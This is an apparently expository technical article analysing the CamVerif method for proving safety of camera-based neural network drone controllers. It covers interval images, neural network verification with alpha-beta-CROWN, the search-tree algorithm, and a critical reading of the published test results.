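A formula in step 3 of the published algorithm does not match the renderer. It gives every pixel of a triangle the colour of the triangle's first vertex, while the renderer blends the colours of all three vertices. The proof depends on the recorded colour range containing the renderer's colour, but with this formula it does not always do so.

In the earlier example of a triangle with red values of 200, 100 and 0 at its vertices, the renderer gives one pixel a red value of 125, but the published formula gives that pixel the range [200, 200]. The true image therefore falls outside the interval image, and a safety proof based on the interval image could miss the direction the drone takes.

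The mismatch has no effect when the three vertices of each triangle have the same colour, since blending equal colours gives the same colour. This is true of the two-triangle example and of the example scene in the 2023 paper by Habeeb and colleagues, where every vertex is the same green. In scenes with shading or colour gradients, soundness depends on whether the program follows the printed formula, which users can check in the public code.

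When a triangle is entirely in view, the correction doesn't widen the pixel intervals. The triangle's outline is the same throughout an invariant region, and so are each pixel's weights. The program can therefore compute the blended colour once and record it as [125, 125].

Clipped triangles need a range of colours rather than a single value, because the colour of a new vertex changes as the vertex slides along the side. Suppose the red value falls evenly from 200 at one end of a side to 0 at the other, and the new vertex moves between 30% and 32% of the way along. Its red value then lies in [136, 140]. The program could blend the lower and upper ends of such ranges as it does for depths. Clipped triangles also left a gap in the proof for invariant regions, because colour and depth could change within one pixel. The published algorithm already handles the depth, so blending the colour ranges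 would fill the rest of the gap.

A cruder solution gives each pixel the range from the smallest to the largest of the triangle's vertex colours. A blend never falls outside that range, so the result is sound. However, every pixel in the example would then have a red range of [0, 200], even where the exact value is known.

### Ranges wider than they need to be

Even with the colours corrected, the depth-union can produce wider ranges than the canonical interval image, partly because it compares depths as if each triangle had its own camera.

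Suppose the region is 1 cm deep and a grey panel stands 5 mm in front of a red one. Their depth intervals, in metres, might be [10, 10.01] and [10.005, 10.015]. The grey panel is nearer from every camera position, but the intervals overlap, so the algorithm keeps both panels and adds red to the grey panel's pixels. For surfaces that face the camera, this error can occur only if they are within about 1 cm of each other, or about a metre if the region is one metre deep. Steeply slanted surfaces have wider depth intervals even in a small region, because a pixel's weights change when a vertex jumps.

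Dividing the scene into triangles causes a different error. A rectangular wall consists of two triangles that meet along a diagonal. If a corner of the wall jumps to another pixel as the camera moves, some pixels along the diagonal switch from one triangle to the other. The wall covers these pixels from every camera position, but neither triangle does so alone. Both triangles' depth intervals therefore end at infinity, and the algorithm includes the colours of whatever stands behind the wall. Treating the wall as one flat polygon would avoid this error.

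The interval image can also include background colour at pixels where the background is never visible. For example, a red triangle might cover a pixel from only some camera positions in the region, while a large blue wall behind the triangle covers that pixel from every position. The camera can see only red or blue there, so the tightest green range is [0, 0]. But the triangle's colour range already includes the white background, because the triangle misses the pixel from some positions. The algorithm keeps the triangle with this full colour range, so it gives green the range [0, 255].

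The program could easily remove this last error by storing each triangle's colour separately from the background and adding the background only when m is infinite. The changed rule would still be sound. If the camera can see the background at a pixel, every triangle misses that pixel from at least one position, so every upper end is infinite.

These errors depend on how a scene is arranged, so their total effect is hard to predict from the algorithm. The drone and warehouse tests measured it indirectly, by counting the directions the network could still rule out.

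### Relations between pixels

An interval image also loses information, even when its ranges are exact, because it records the range of values each pixel can take but not which pixel values occur together.

Suppose a thin dark post stands in front of a bright wall, and it appears in one pixel from some camera positions and in the adjacent pixel from the others. If dark is 0 and bright is 1, the only possible images of these two pixels are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The tightest interval image gives each pixel the range [0, 1], so it also includes images in which both pixels are dark or both are bright.

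A network that adds the two values would always get 1 from a real camera image but [0, 2] from the interval image, so the analysis could report a turn that no starting position can produce.

A more precise network verifier doesn't help. In the earlier example with two neurons, bounding each neuron by straight lines gave the exact answer because both neurons depended on the same input x. But here the two pixels are separate inputs, and the interval image doesn't record how they are related. The sum can be 0 or 2 on the set of images the verifier receives, so even an exact evaluation of the network returns those values.

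An interval image also loses the dependence between the three colour channels of a single pixel. A pixel that is either red or green gets a red range of [0, 255] and a green range of [0, 255], which together also allow black and yellow. Each range includes every value between its extremes, so the interval image allows any shade of grey for a pixel that can only be black or white.

In the image of the red triangle, the 31 changing pixels in column 8 are never red at the same time as the 15 along the slanted side, so the triangle has either 240 red pixels or 224. In the interval image, all 46 pixels vary independently, and the number of pure red pixels can be anything from 209 to 255. If a network estimated distance from an obstacle's apparent size, the analysis would have to allow for triangles smaller or larger than any the camera can see. The scene has only one triangle, so the depth-union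 gives the canonical interval image, and these extra sizes do not come from the errors described in the previous part.

One way to keep the connection is to bound each pixel by linear functions of the vehicle's state instead of a fixed range, as Estornell and colleagues do. If one pixel's brightness is x and another's is 1 − x, their sum is 1 for every x. Linear bounds work best when colours change gradually. The drone's pixels jump from one colour to another, and a straight line that must stay above or below a jump fits poorly near it.

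For the drone, the remaining option is to use a smaller region. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that, with a learned model of a camera, a wide cell of vehicle states produced a wide range of images, which led to loose bounds on the controller's actions.

The position of the cuts matters as well as their number. The red triangle's vertices change column at x = 0.1051, to four decimal places. Cutting the square of positions exactly there would leave one image on each side, and both interval images would be exact. Cutting it in half at x = 0.105 makes the left half's interval image exact, but the right half still contains a strip about a tenth of a millimetre wide where the camera takes the same image as in the left half. The right half's interval image therefore has the same 46 uncertain pixels as before.

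## From the interval image to the positions the vehicle can reach

After computing the interval image, the method finds every direction the network could choose on it. CamVerif, Habeeb and colleagues' implementation of their 2024 method, uses alpha-beta-CROWN for this step, a neural-network verifier that builds on the CROWN bounds from the first section. CamVerif then moves the whole region in each direction that remains possible and repeats the process from the new positions.

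### One query for each direction

The drone's network has three convolutional layers, in which each neuron reads a small patch of the layer before it, and two fully connected layers. These produce three scores, one per direction, and a final step picks the largest. Habeeb and colleagues query the verifier once for each direction. "Left" is possible if at least one image in the interval image gives

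s_left ≥ s_straight and s_left ≥ s_right.

If the answer is yes for straight and no for left and right, the drone flies straight from every position in the region, no matter how many different images the camera can take there.

To rule out "left", the verifier has to show that for every image in the set, some other score is higher than s_left. In the simplest case, the same score is higher for all of them. If that score is s_straight, let F be s_straight − s_left. "Left" is then impossible if F is positive for every image in the set. CROWN computes a lower bound on F by working backwards from the output, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes. CROWN replaces each ReLU with a straight line until the bound is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

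Such a sum is smallest when each pixel with a positive weight takes the lower end of its range and each pixel with a negative weight takes the upper end. For example, if the bound is 3 + 2p − 4q, with p in [0, 1] and q in [0, 0.5], its minimum is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, which is above zero, so "left" is impossible.

### Branch and bound

A minimum below zero settles nothing, because the bound may simply be too loose. The verifier can then try different lines. Suppose z lies in [−1, 1] and

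F = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.2.

ReLU(z) never falls below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the lower bound on F is 0.2 − 0.5z, which can be as low as −0.3. With α = 0.5, the two z terms cancel and F is at least 0.2, which proves the point. The tool adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, which improves them in small steps, according to the developers' description reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

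When no choice of slopes gives a tight enough bound for the whole set of images, the verifier uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. In the example, F = 0.5z + 0.2 when z ≥ 0 and F = −0.5z + 0.2 when z ≤ 0, so F is at least 0.2 in both cases. The "beta" part of the tool includes the conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 when computing the bounds.

The verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this approach for control problems, with tens of thousands of boxes processed at once on a graphics processor. Input splitting suits a vehicle state of four or six numbers. An image of 7,203 numbers can have far too many wide ranges to halve one by one, so splitting on neurons is usually more practical for images.

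A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite yes or no. This is possible for ReLU networks because each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. If N neurons could do either, there are at most 2^N cases, and in each case the scores are linear functions of the pixels. Thirty such neurons allow more than a billion cases, so checking them is only practical if the bounds eliminate large groups at once.

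The verifier is complete with respect to the interval image, which includes images the camera can't produce, like those of the post in the previous section. It may correctly return "yes" because of one of these impossible images, and more computing time won't change that.

### What a timeout costs

Complete verifiers can run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report an experiment in which alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks, split evenly across six image classifiers. It failed to finish 2,994 tasks overall and 14.33% of the tasks for one classifier. Each task allowed every pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255. An interval image has exact values at many pixels and very wide ranges at others, so the verifier's failure rate on interval images could be higher or lower.

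In the competition, a timeout scores nothing, a correct answer scores 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The published reachability algorithm has no step for a query that times out, but a sound program has to treat the direction as possible, because dropping it could leave out a real path. This adds work, since the search then has to follow a branch that may not exist.

Few verifiers would do better than alpha-beta-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same combination of linear bounds, graphics processors and branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues note that tools of this type performed best in both years. MATLAB has had an interface to alpha-beta-CROWN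 since release R2026a, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

One set of competition problems, MetaRoom, closely resembles the drone's problem. Each MetaRoom problem gives lower and upper bounds for every pixel of a 32-by-56 colour image as a camera moves or turns in an indoor scene. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm in either direction. The drone's one-centimetre cube is 500 times as wide as that range, so good results on MetaRoom are weak evidence of good results on regions of that size.

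### The search tree

CheckSafetyII, the main procedure in CamVerif, records its progress in a tree. Each node is a region of positions, and the root is the initial region. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. It picks a node M that has no children yet and does not lie wholly beyond the target plane.
2. It computes the interval image of M and asks the verifier which directions are possible.
3. For each possible direction, it adds τ·u to every position in M. The result is the post region N, which becomes a child of M.
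4. It takes the convex hull of M and N and tests whether any triangle in the scene touches it.
5. If a triangle does, it runs a second procedure, CheckReach, to find out whether the collision is real. If it is, the search stops and returns "unsafe".

When every remaining end of the tree lies beyond the target plane, the search returns "safe".

The moves don't change a region's size or shape, so if the initial region is a one-centimetre cube, every node in the tree is also a one-centimetre cube. The overapproximation therefore adds more cubes, rather than enlarging the box as it did in the first section's example of a vehicle steering towards zero.

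Extra positions enter the tree even when the verifier's answers match the real camera. Suppose the drone turns left from one quarter of the cube and flies straight from the rest. Both directions are possible, so CheckSafetyII moves the full cube both ways. The drone cannot reach three-quarters of the positions in the left-hand child by that path.

### Tracing a collision back

Because of these extra positions, a collision in the tree may be spurious. CheckReach first sweeps the triangle forward by one step in the drone's direction and takes the overlap with N. This overlap, R, contains the end positions of all the drones that would have passed through the triangle during the step.

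CheckReach then goes back along the path to the nearest earlier node with more than one possible direction. If there isn't one, every drone from the initial region follows this path, and the collision is real. Otherwise, CheckReach undoes the moves since that branching node by subtracting their vectors from R. The result, R′, is the part of the branching node from which a drone on this path would hit the triangle. CheckReach doesn't need to check the nodes in between because each has only one possible direction.

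The question is now whether any drone in R′ really takes the direction that leads to the triangle. CheckReach computes a new interval image for R′ alone. (The published listing prints R at this point, but the paper's text and worked example use the piece at the branching node.) A smaller region usually has fewer changing pixels, so the verifier may now be able to rule out more directions. If only the path's direction remains, CheckReach keeps the whole of R′. In all other cases, it calls a third procedure, Decompose:

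1. Decompose puts a box around R′, divides it into n³ equal cubes and keeps the parts that overlap R′.
2. It computes an interval image for each part. It confirms the part if the path's direction is the only one possible and discards it if that direction is impossible. All other parts go into another round of splitting.
3. After k rounds, it divides whatever is left into invariant regions and runs the network on the single image of each.

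Habeeb and colleagues leave n and k as adjustable settings. If Decompose confirms no parts, the collision is spurious and the main search continues. Otherwise, CheckReach traces each confirmed part back to the previous branching node and repeats the test. The collision is real if any part passes the test at every branching node back to the root.

### A path with numbers

The following example uses invented numbers. The initial region is a cube one centimetre on a side, and each step is one metre long. Flying straight moves the drone 100 cm forward. Flying left moves it 86.6 cm forward and 50 cm to the left. The verifier has ruled out "right" at the initial cube.

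| Region | Sideways position (cm) | Forward distance (cm) | Possible directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cube | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | left, straight |
| After left | −50 to −49 | 86.6 to 87.6 | straight |
| After left, straight | −50 to −49 | 186.6 to 187.6 | not yet computed |

A flat panel stands 150 cm ahead of the starting point. It covers every height the drone could have and runs from −49.4 to −45 cm sideways. The second step crosses the 150 cm mark, and its convex hull touches the panel.

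Sweeping the panel forward by one step and taking the overlap with the last cube gives a slab from −49.4 to −49 cm, with the cube's full height and depth. The cube after "left" has only one possible direction, so the nearest branching node is the initial cube. Undoing both moves puts the slab between 0.6 and 1 cm. A drone that starts there and turns left will hit the panel.

Suppose the verifier still finds both directions possible on the slab's interval image. With n = 2, Decompose cuts the slab into eight pieces measuring 0.2 by 0.5 by 0.5 cm. The pieces are boxes, rather than cubes as in the published description, because the slab is thin. If the verifier rules out "left" on all eight, the collision is spurious. The check has taken nine new interval images and up to 27 queries.

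This would happen if, for example, the network turned left only from starting positions below 0.3 cm. A drone starting there would pass the panel at least 3 mm to the left of its edge. The collision would come from moving the whole cube left, including the part from which the drone actually flies straight.

If "left" had been the only possible direction on even one piece, CheckReach would have found a real collision, since the initial cube has no earlier branching node. A second round would cut each piece that still allowed both directions into eight pieces of 0.1 by 0.25 by 0.25 cm.

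### Why splitting may never finish

More splitting cannot always settle the question. Suppose the network outputs "straight" everywhere in a piece, but a vertex jumps to another pixel somewhere inside it. The jump adds impossible images to the interval image, and the network would output "left" on one of them. As with the red triangle, any smaller piece that contains the jump has the same uncertain pixels, so the analysis still cannot rule out "left" there.

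The positions where a vertex jumps form a flat surface. If this surface crosses a cube from side to side, it typically passes through four of the eight smaller cubes after one round of splitting, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. Each round halves the volume in doubt but quadruples the number of cubes in doubt.

Invariant regions avoid this problem because their borders follow the jumps. They are also easier to compute for a small piece than for the full cube. In the earlier rough count, with a thousand vertices ten metres away, a slice of the one-centimetre cube had 6,417 rectangles. A slice one-eighth as wide and high would have about 120. With ten thousand vertices, however, the small slice would have about 10,000 rectangles, and there might be hundreds of pieces to divide.

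### What the theorem guarantees

Habeeb and colleagues prove that CheckSafetyII is sound and complete, meaning it returns "safe" if and only if every trajectory from the initial region is safe.

The proof that the verifier misses no collision follows a real drone's path through the tree. At each node on this path, the interval image contains the image the drone's camera takes, so the verifier keeps the direction the drone chooses and the path stays inside the tree. If the drone hits a triangle, the corresponding hull touches that triangle, and CheckReach includes the drone's starting position among those it traces back to.

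The other half of the proof shows that every "unsafe" answer comes from a real collision. CheckReach accepts a piece only if every position in it takes the path's direction at the branching node. Habeeb and colleagues repeat this argument at each earlier branching node and arrive at a set of starting positions that all lead to the collision.

Completeness depends on the exact fallback. Without it, a piece that contains a jump could stay undecided forever, and the algorithm would have to return "unknown" or report a collision that might be spurious. The fallback uses the same division into invariant regions that made AirVerif fail on large scenes. The theorem guarantees that the division ends but gives no time limit, and five of CamVerif's longer test runs had no answer after 20 hours.

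This difficulty arises only if a run needs the fallback, which is used for pieces still in doubt after k rounds. If no hull touches a triangle, or if splitting alone rules out every collision, the "safe" answer depends only on soundness. An "unsafe" answer is just as valid if it comes from pieces that splitting has confirmed.

The printed algorithm also has a small gap at the target plane. A trajectory counts as safe once it reaches the target without a collision, but CheckSafetyII keeps moving a whole cube if any part of it is still short of the plane. The part that has already arrived takes an extra step, so if an obstacle stands just beyond the plane, the algorithm could report a collision that happens only after the drone has reached the target. Cutting off the part beyond the plane, as AirVerif does, would fix this.

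The proof also relies on the interval image and the verifier being correct. The interval image must treat blended colours correctly, as discussed in the previous section. The verifier's correctness is harder to guarantee in practice because computers round numbers. When two directions have almost equal scores, rounding could make the drone's computer choose a different one from the verifier. The 2026 competition also recorded one result from the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or missing its counterexample.

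The theorem also relies on AirVerif's assumptions: a fixed camera orientation, a static scene, some minimum forward progress towards a target plane, and straight flight at constant velocity between images. Straight flight lets CheckReach undo a move exactly by subtracting one vector. The network must also choose from a finite set of directions. If it could output any steering angle, a region would spread out as it moved instead of keeping its shape.

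Habeeb and colleagues wrote in 2023 that replacing the point-sized drone with a flat-sided body would be an easy extension. In 2024 they listed vehicle orientation, changing scenes and multiple sensors as future work.

### How one wrong direction spreads

Each direction that the verifier wrongly keeps adds a branch to the tree. Suppose the drone flies straight at every step, but the interval images always leave "left" possible too. After ten steps, the tree has 2^10 = 1,024 paths, and the drone follows only one of them.

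Many of these paths end in the same cube, because the order of the moves doesn't affect the final position. For example, "left, straight" and "straight, left" lead to the same cube. The 1,024 paths end in only 11 cubes, one for each possible number of left moves. With the one-metre steps of the example, these cubes are spread over five metres, although the real drones all end in a single one-centimetre cube. If all three directions stay possible, 59,049 paths end in 66 cubes spread over ten metres.

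A program can save a lot of work by analysing each distinct cube once. CamVerif probably does this, since it reported only 403 nodes for a scene in which it ruled out no directions, while a full ten-step tree would have 88,573. Sharing cubes doesn't simplify the collision check as much. Five left turns and five straight moves lead to the same cube in any of 252 orders, and each order passes through different branching nodes. A collision in that cube is spurious only if CheckReach can rule out all 252 paths.

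False branches can also lead to more false branches. They may bring the cube close to obstacles that real drones never approach, where the interval images are wider and the verifier is likely to keep more directions.

CamVerif refines a region only after it finds a collision, so a false branch that hits nothing continues all the way to the target. This takes extra time but doesn't change the answer. Splitting the initial cube into eight before the search might remove such a branch at the first step, but it would require eight interval images where one might have been enough.

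## How region size and scene detail affected precision in the drone and warehouse tests

Habeeb and colleagues tested CamVerif in 33 runs, on scenes with between 36 and 95,850 edges. It found 21 runs safe and seven unsafe, and ran for 20 hours without reaching a verdict in the other five. Based on these results, CamVerif can almost certainly handle far more detailed scenes than AirVerif. How well the interval images narrowed down the vehicle's behaviour is harder to tell from the published counts. The effect of region size is harder still to tell, because only one pair of runs varies it.

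### The vehicles and their scenes

The two vehicles are the road-following drone, which has a 49-by-49 camera, and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. Habeeb and colleagues built a 3D model of a warehouse, labelled computer-drawn images of it by hand and trained the robot's network on them. This network has two convolutional layers, one fewer than the drone's, and two fully connected layers. The robot's camera and movements are similar to the drone's.

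The warehouse is arguably better suited to this kind of proof because the robot always works in the same building. One model can cover most of what its camera will see, apart from small changes such as moved objects. A drone that follows public roads would need a new model and proof for each road.

Most of the small scenes, env1 to env17, come from the AirVerif tests. The larger ones include a group of buildings, a street, two scenes with trees and five warehouses. There are also two city scenes, OSM1 and OSM2. OSM1 models part of London using OpenStreetMap data. The paper reports a one-centimetre starting cube for the Buildings scene and mentions only one exception, a three-centimetre cube in env2, so the other runs presumably used one-centimetre cubes too.

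### CamVerif and AirVerif on the same scenes

The table shows 12 of the 28 completed runs, all of which ended in a verdict of "safe". At each node of CamVerif's search tree, the verifier can rule out at most two of the three directions, because the vehicle must take one of them.

| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Nodes | Directions ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| env1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 2 min 58 s | 3 min 24 s | 12 | 24 of 36 (67%) |
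| env5 | 186 | 10.5 m | 18 min 16 s | 8 min 47 s | 12 | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| env12 | 313 | 10.5 m | 40 min 9 s | 1 h 57 min | 548 | 220 of 1,644 (13%) |
| env7 | 636 | 10.5 m | 27 min 38 s | 4 h 45 min | 145 | 121 of 435 (28%) |
| env8 | 786 | 10.5 m | no answer | 1 h 14 min | 153 | 126 of 459 (27%) |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no answer | 48 min 22 s | 12 | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| Street | 7,779 | 6.5 m | no answer | 3 h 5 min | 44 | 53 of 132 (40%) |
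| Warehouse 1 | 8,844 | 10.5 m | no answer | 1 h 11 min | 73 | 45 of 219 (21%) |
| PineTree | 11,091 | 6.5 m | no answer | 1 h 4 min | 9 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no answer | 35 h 37 min | 218 | 81 of 654 (12%) |
| OSM1 | 68,400 | 10.5 m | no answer | 82 h 25 min | 403 | 0 of 1,209 (0%) |
| OSM2 | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no answer | 76 h 25 min | 397 | 5 of 1,191 (0.4%) |

AirVerif finished 15 of the 28 runs. It got stuck on all 12 scenes with 786 or more edges, usually because a call to the Z3 solver never returned. It also got stuck on the three-centimetre cube in env2, a scene with only 39 edges.

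In the Buildings scene, AirVerif had found only 22 invariant regions after nine hours, while the interval image took three minutes. CamVerif needed only 12 nodes to reach the target, so the whole proof took 48 minutes.

On the small scenes, the older tool usually wins. AirVerif was faster in 12 of the 15 runs that both tools finished, and more than 20% faster in eight. CamVerif was more than 20% faster in three, and the other four were closer than that. (Habeeb and colleagues give a tally more favourable to CamVerif: five runs for AirVerif, four for CamVerif and six close ones. The printed times do not support it.)

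Even this comparison is rough. Fourteen of the 15 runs also appear in the 2023 paper by Habeeb and colleagues, and the AirVerif times match to the second in 13 of them. The exception is env3, listed at 195 seconds in 2023 and 95 seconds in 2024, which looks like a misprint. But the target plane is 9.5 metres ahead in the 2023 paper and 10.5 metres ahead in the 2024 paper, so either the two papers measure the distance differently or the CamVerif runs covered an extra metre.

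CamVerif's time per node rises slowly with scene detail. It spent about 17 seconds on each node in env1 and about 11 and a half minutes in OSM2, which is 41 times as long for a scene with 2,660 times as many edges. OSM2 also had 33 times as many nodes, which increased the total time about as much. The number of nodes depends partly on how many directions the verifier can rule out, and so on how precise the interval images are.

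### How far a region shifts the picture

Region size affects precision by moving points across the image. Before rounding, a point that lies X to the side of the camera and Z in front of it falls in column u = l·X/(pw·Z), where l is the focal length and pw the width of a pixel. If the camera moves sideways by w, then X changes by w and the point moves by

l·w/(pw·Z) pixels.

The shift is proportional to the width of the region and inversely proportional to the distance. Making the cube three times as wide therefore has the same effect as bringing the whole scene to a third of its distance.

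If the camera moves forward by w, Z shrinks to Z − w and the point moves by u·w/(Z − w) pixels. A point straight ahead has u = 0 and does not move. A point at the edge of the drone's image moves the most, about 36% as far as it would if the camera moved sideways by w.

The table lists shifts calculated for the drone's camera and for the 1,920-pixel camera that Habeeb and colleagues used for illustrations in 2023. Both cameras have the same focal length and canvas.

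| Camera movement | Distance to the point | 49 pixels wide | 1,920 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm sideways | 10 m | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| 1 cm sideways | 1 m | 0.68 | 26.8 |
| 3 cm sideways | 10 m | 0.21 | 8.0 |
| 3 cm sideways | 1 m | 2.05 | 80.4 |
| 1 cm forward, point at the edge | 10 m | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 cm forward, point at the edge | 1 m | 0.25 | 9.7 |
| 3 cm forward, point at the edge | 10 m | 0.07 | 2.9 |
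| 3 cm forward, point at the edge | 1 m | 0.76 | 29.7 |

At ten metres, about 21% of vertices change pixel column somewhere in the three-centimetre cube, compared with 7% in the one-centimetre cube. At one metre, every vertex crosses at least two column boundaries in the three-centimetre cube, so each vertical edge of a nearby object has an uncertain strip at least two pixels wide.

A sideways shift of one centimetre moves a surface ten metres away by about 0.14% of the image's width with either camera, so a sharper camera does not make a larger part of the picture uncertain. It does change how the uncertainty is spread. With the coarse camera, an edge often looks exactly the same from every position in the cube, and occasionally it jumps by a full pixel. The fine camera always picks up some change in the edge within the cube, so almost every outline in its interval image has a blurred border.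 Its images also contain 6.2 million numbers instead of 7,203, which makes each query to the verifier much harder.

Distance and resolution also cancel out for a single object. An object of width W spans l·W/(pw·Z) pixels, and a region of width w shifts it by l·w/(pw·Z), so the fraction of its width that becomes uncertain is w/W. If the region is a one-centimetre cube, a tree trunk 10 cm wide has a core about 9 cm wide that covers the same pixels in every image. With a three-centimetre cube, the core is about 7 cm wide. Apart from the effects of rounding, an object narrower than the cube has no such core, so its interval image has no pixel where the object is certain to appear.

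None of this shows how many directions the network might choose. A few uncertain pixels can change the choice if the network's scores are nearly equal, while hundreds may make no difference if one score is far ahead.

### One scene and two sizes of cube

Two runs in env2 come closest to testing the effect of region size. Starting from the one-centimetre cube, CamVerif proved the scene safe in 3 hours and 9 minutes. It encountered three spurious collisions and needed 240 pieces to dismiss them. It ruled out 124 of 252 directions, or 49%.

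Starting from the three-centimetre cube, the analysis found a real collision after 63 minutes. This run had one spurious collision and ten pieces, and ruled out 161 of 1,173 directions (14%).

The pixel shifts would suggest a lower share, but the two runs are too different for a clean comparison. The larger cube has 27 times the volume, and the true answer changed from safe to unsafe, so even a perfect interval image could not have shown the second run to be safe. If the larger cube contains the smaller one, as their labels in the paper suggest, every colliding flight starts in the part that the first run did not cover.

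Some of the surviving directions in the second run are probably real too. When a cube is three times as wide, the network is more likely to turn left from one part of it and fly straight from another. An exact analysis would have to keep both directions for such a cube, so its share would also fall. The counts don't separate these real directions from those that survive only because the interval image is too loose.

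The second run stopped as soon as it confirmed a collision, and its 391 nodes are only those the search visited first. The first run followed every branch to the target. If the three-centimetre cube had been safe, proving it would have required searching the rest of the tree, so the second run's shorter running time doesn't show that larger cubes take less time to verify.

Neither paper includes a test that varies only region size. In 2023, Habeeb and colleagues listed the size of the initial region among the factors that determine running time, but they used a smaller region only in env8, after the solver had timed out. A fairly easy experiment could isolate the effect of region size by placing cubes of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 cm around the same point and counting the possible directions at the first node only, where neither early stopping nor false branches can distort the count. In small scenes,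 AirVerif could supply the exact list of directions for comparison.

### How much the interval images ruled out

Habeeb and colleagues conclude that the overapproximation in their interval images "does not significantly impact precision". Their main evidence is that CamVerif ruled out 35.63% of directions on average, a little over half of the possible maximum of two in three.

That average is difficult to reproduce. Averaging the runs' shares gives 43.9% for the 28 completed runs and 38.6% when the five unfinished ones are included. More seriously, such an average gives a run with nine nodes as much weight as a run with 403. Across all the completed runs, 1,421 of 9,573 directions were ruled out, or 14.8%, which leaves an average of about 2.6 of the three directions per node.

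The two figures differ so much because precise runs are short. Twelve of the 28 runs reached the maximum of 67%, but together they contain only 96 of the 3,191 nodes. When the verifier leaves one direction at every node, the search is a single chain of cubes and soon ends. When it leaves two or three, the search branches and adds many more nodes to the total. The total therefore has the opposite bias from the average, because every failure to rule out a direction creates more nodes at which the verifier can fail. The interval images seem to have been as informative as possible in many short runs but to have helped the verifier little in most of the long ones.

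Scene detail does not explain which runs went well. PineTree has 11,091 edges and reached the maximum, while env12 has 313 and reached only 13%. In four of the five warehouses, the number of edges ranges from 8,334 to 50,376, but the share stays between 12% and 14%. This makes sense because the depth-union drops hidden triangles, and a pixel's colour range stays narrow if the remaining triangles have nearly the same colour. Thousands of edges on a distant or hidden object can therefore add computing time without reducing the image's precision, while a single post close to the camera can reduce it considerably.

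Another possible cause is the network. A line-following robot has to make constant small corrections, so its network may often be close to switching between two directions. That would lower the share in the warehouses even if the interval images were tight.

The verdicts support the claim better than the average does. In 20 of the 21 safe runs, none of the cubes' paths touched an obstacle, so CamVerif needed no refinement. The exception was env2, where CamVerif took more than three hours and AirVerif took 126 seconds. However, a verdict depends on the obstacles' positions as well as the images' precision, and in one scene it did not depend on the images at all.

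### A safety proof that does not need the camera

In OSM1, CamVerif proved the scene safe even though it ruled out none of 1,209 directions. At every cube, the verifier returned left, right and straight as possible directions for the drone, so the search followed every combination of the three. The verdict is correct because none of the resulting paths touched a triangle, and the drone's real path is one of them.

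The same proof would work for any network with these three outputs, even if it picked among them at random. A drone that always turned the same way would drift about 6.1 metres to the side over 10.5 metres, so all possible paths lie within a wedge about 12 metres wide at its far end. The drone never climbs or descends in this model, so the wedge is only as thick as the starting cube, one centimetre. CamVerif effectively showed that this wedge contains no obstacles.

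A program could check the wedge for obstacles without drawing images or running the network, and the check should take far less than 82 hours. It would make sense to run this check first in any scene and compute interval images only if it finds an obstacle.

One advantage of proofs of this kind is that they stay valid when the network changes. Habeeb (2025), in the thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, notes that developers retrain networks as more data becomes available, and looks for ways to transfer a safety proof from one version to the next. In OSM1, no transfer is needed as long as the new network chooses from the same three directions.

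It is unclear why the images were so uninformative. The pixel ranges may have been very wide, and the verifier may also have run out of time on many queries. Smaller regions would address the first problem, and a faster verifier would address the second. The images were almost as uninformative in OSM2, where five of 1,191 directions were ruled out, though those five may have affected the result.

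### Why OSM1 had only 403 nodes

The 403 nodes in OSM1 are far fewer than a full three-way tree would have, which suggests that the code merges cubes that coincide. With merging, one-metre steps and nothing ruled out would give 367 distinct cubes before reaching a target 10.5 metres away, which is close to 403. Slightly shorter steps would account for most of the difference. A step of about a metre also fits env1, where a single chain of 12 nodes covered the same distance.

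The env12 run doesn't fit. Its search visited 548 nodes over the same stated distance, although it ruled out 220 directions. Ruling out directions can only remove cubes from the search, so if every run used the same step length and merged all coinciding cubes, no run over that distance could have more nodes than OSM1. Perhaps the step length varied between scenes, or the program sometimes treats coinciding cubes as different, for instance because rounding errors make their coordinates differ in the last digit. Neither paper mentions merging, but Habeeb and colleagues have published the code, so readers can check.

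### Five longer flights without a verdict

Habeeb and colleagues also tried five runs with the target plane 25.5 metres away. They stopped each run after 20 hours without having confirmed a collision or proved the scene safe.

| Scene | Nodes | Directions ruled out | Spurious collisions | Pieces from refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 550 | 221 of 1,650 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
| Trees | 198 | 15 of 594 (3%) | 4 | 275 |
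| PineTree | 117 | 4 of 351 (1%) | 2 | 513 |
| Warehouse 4 | 137 | 64 of 411 (16%) | 2 | 77 |
| Warehouse 5 | 140 | 61 of 420 (15%) | 2 | 30 |

Longer distances take much more computing time even if the program merges cubes. With one-metre steps and nothing ruled out, there are about 4,300 distinct cubes within 25.5 metres, nearly 12 times as many as within 10.5 metres. At the Street run's pace of about 130 seconds per node, processing them all would take more than six days.

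False branches are also more likely to hit something on longer paths. Four of the five runs had spurious collisions, and each one leads to further interval images and queries. PineTree produced 513 pieces, while its main search processed only 117 nodes.

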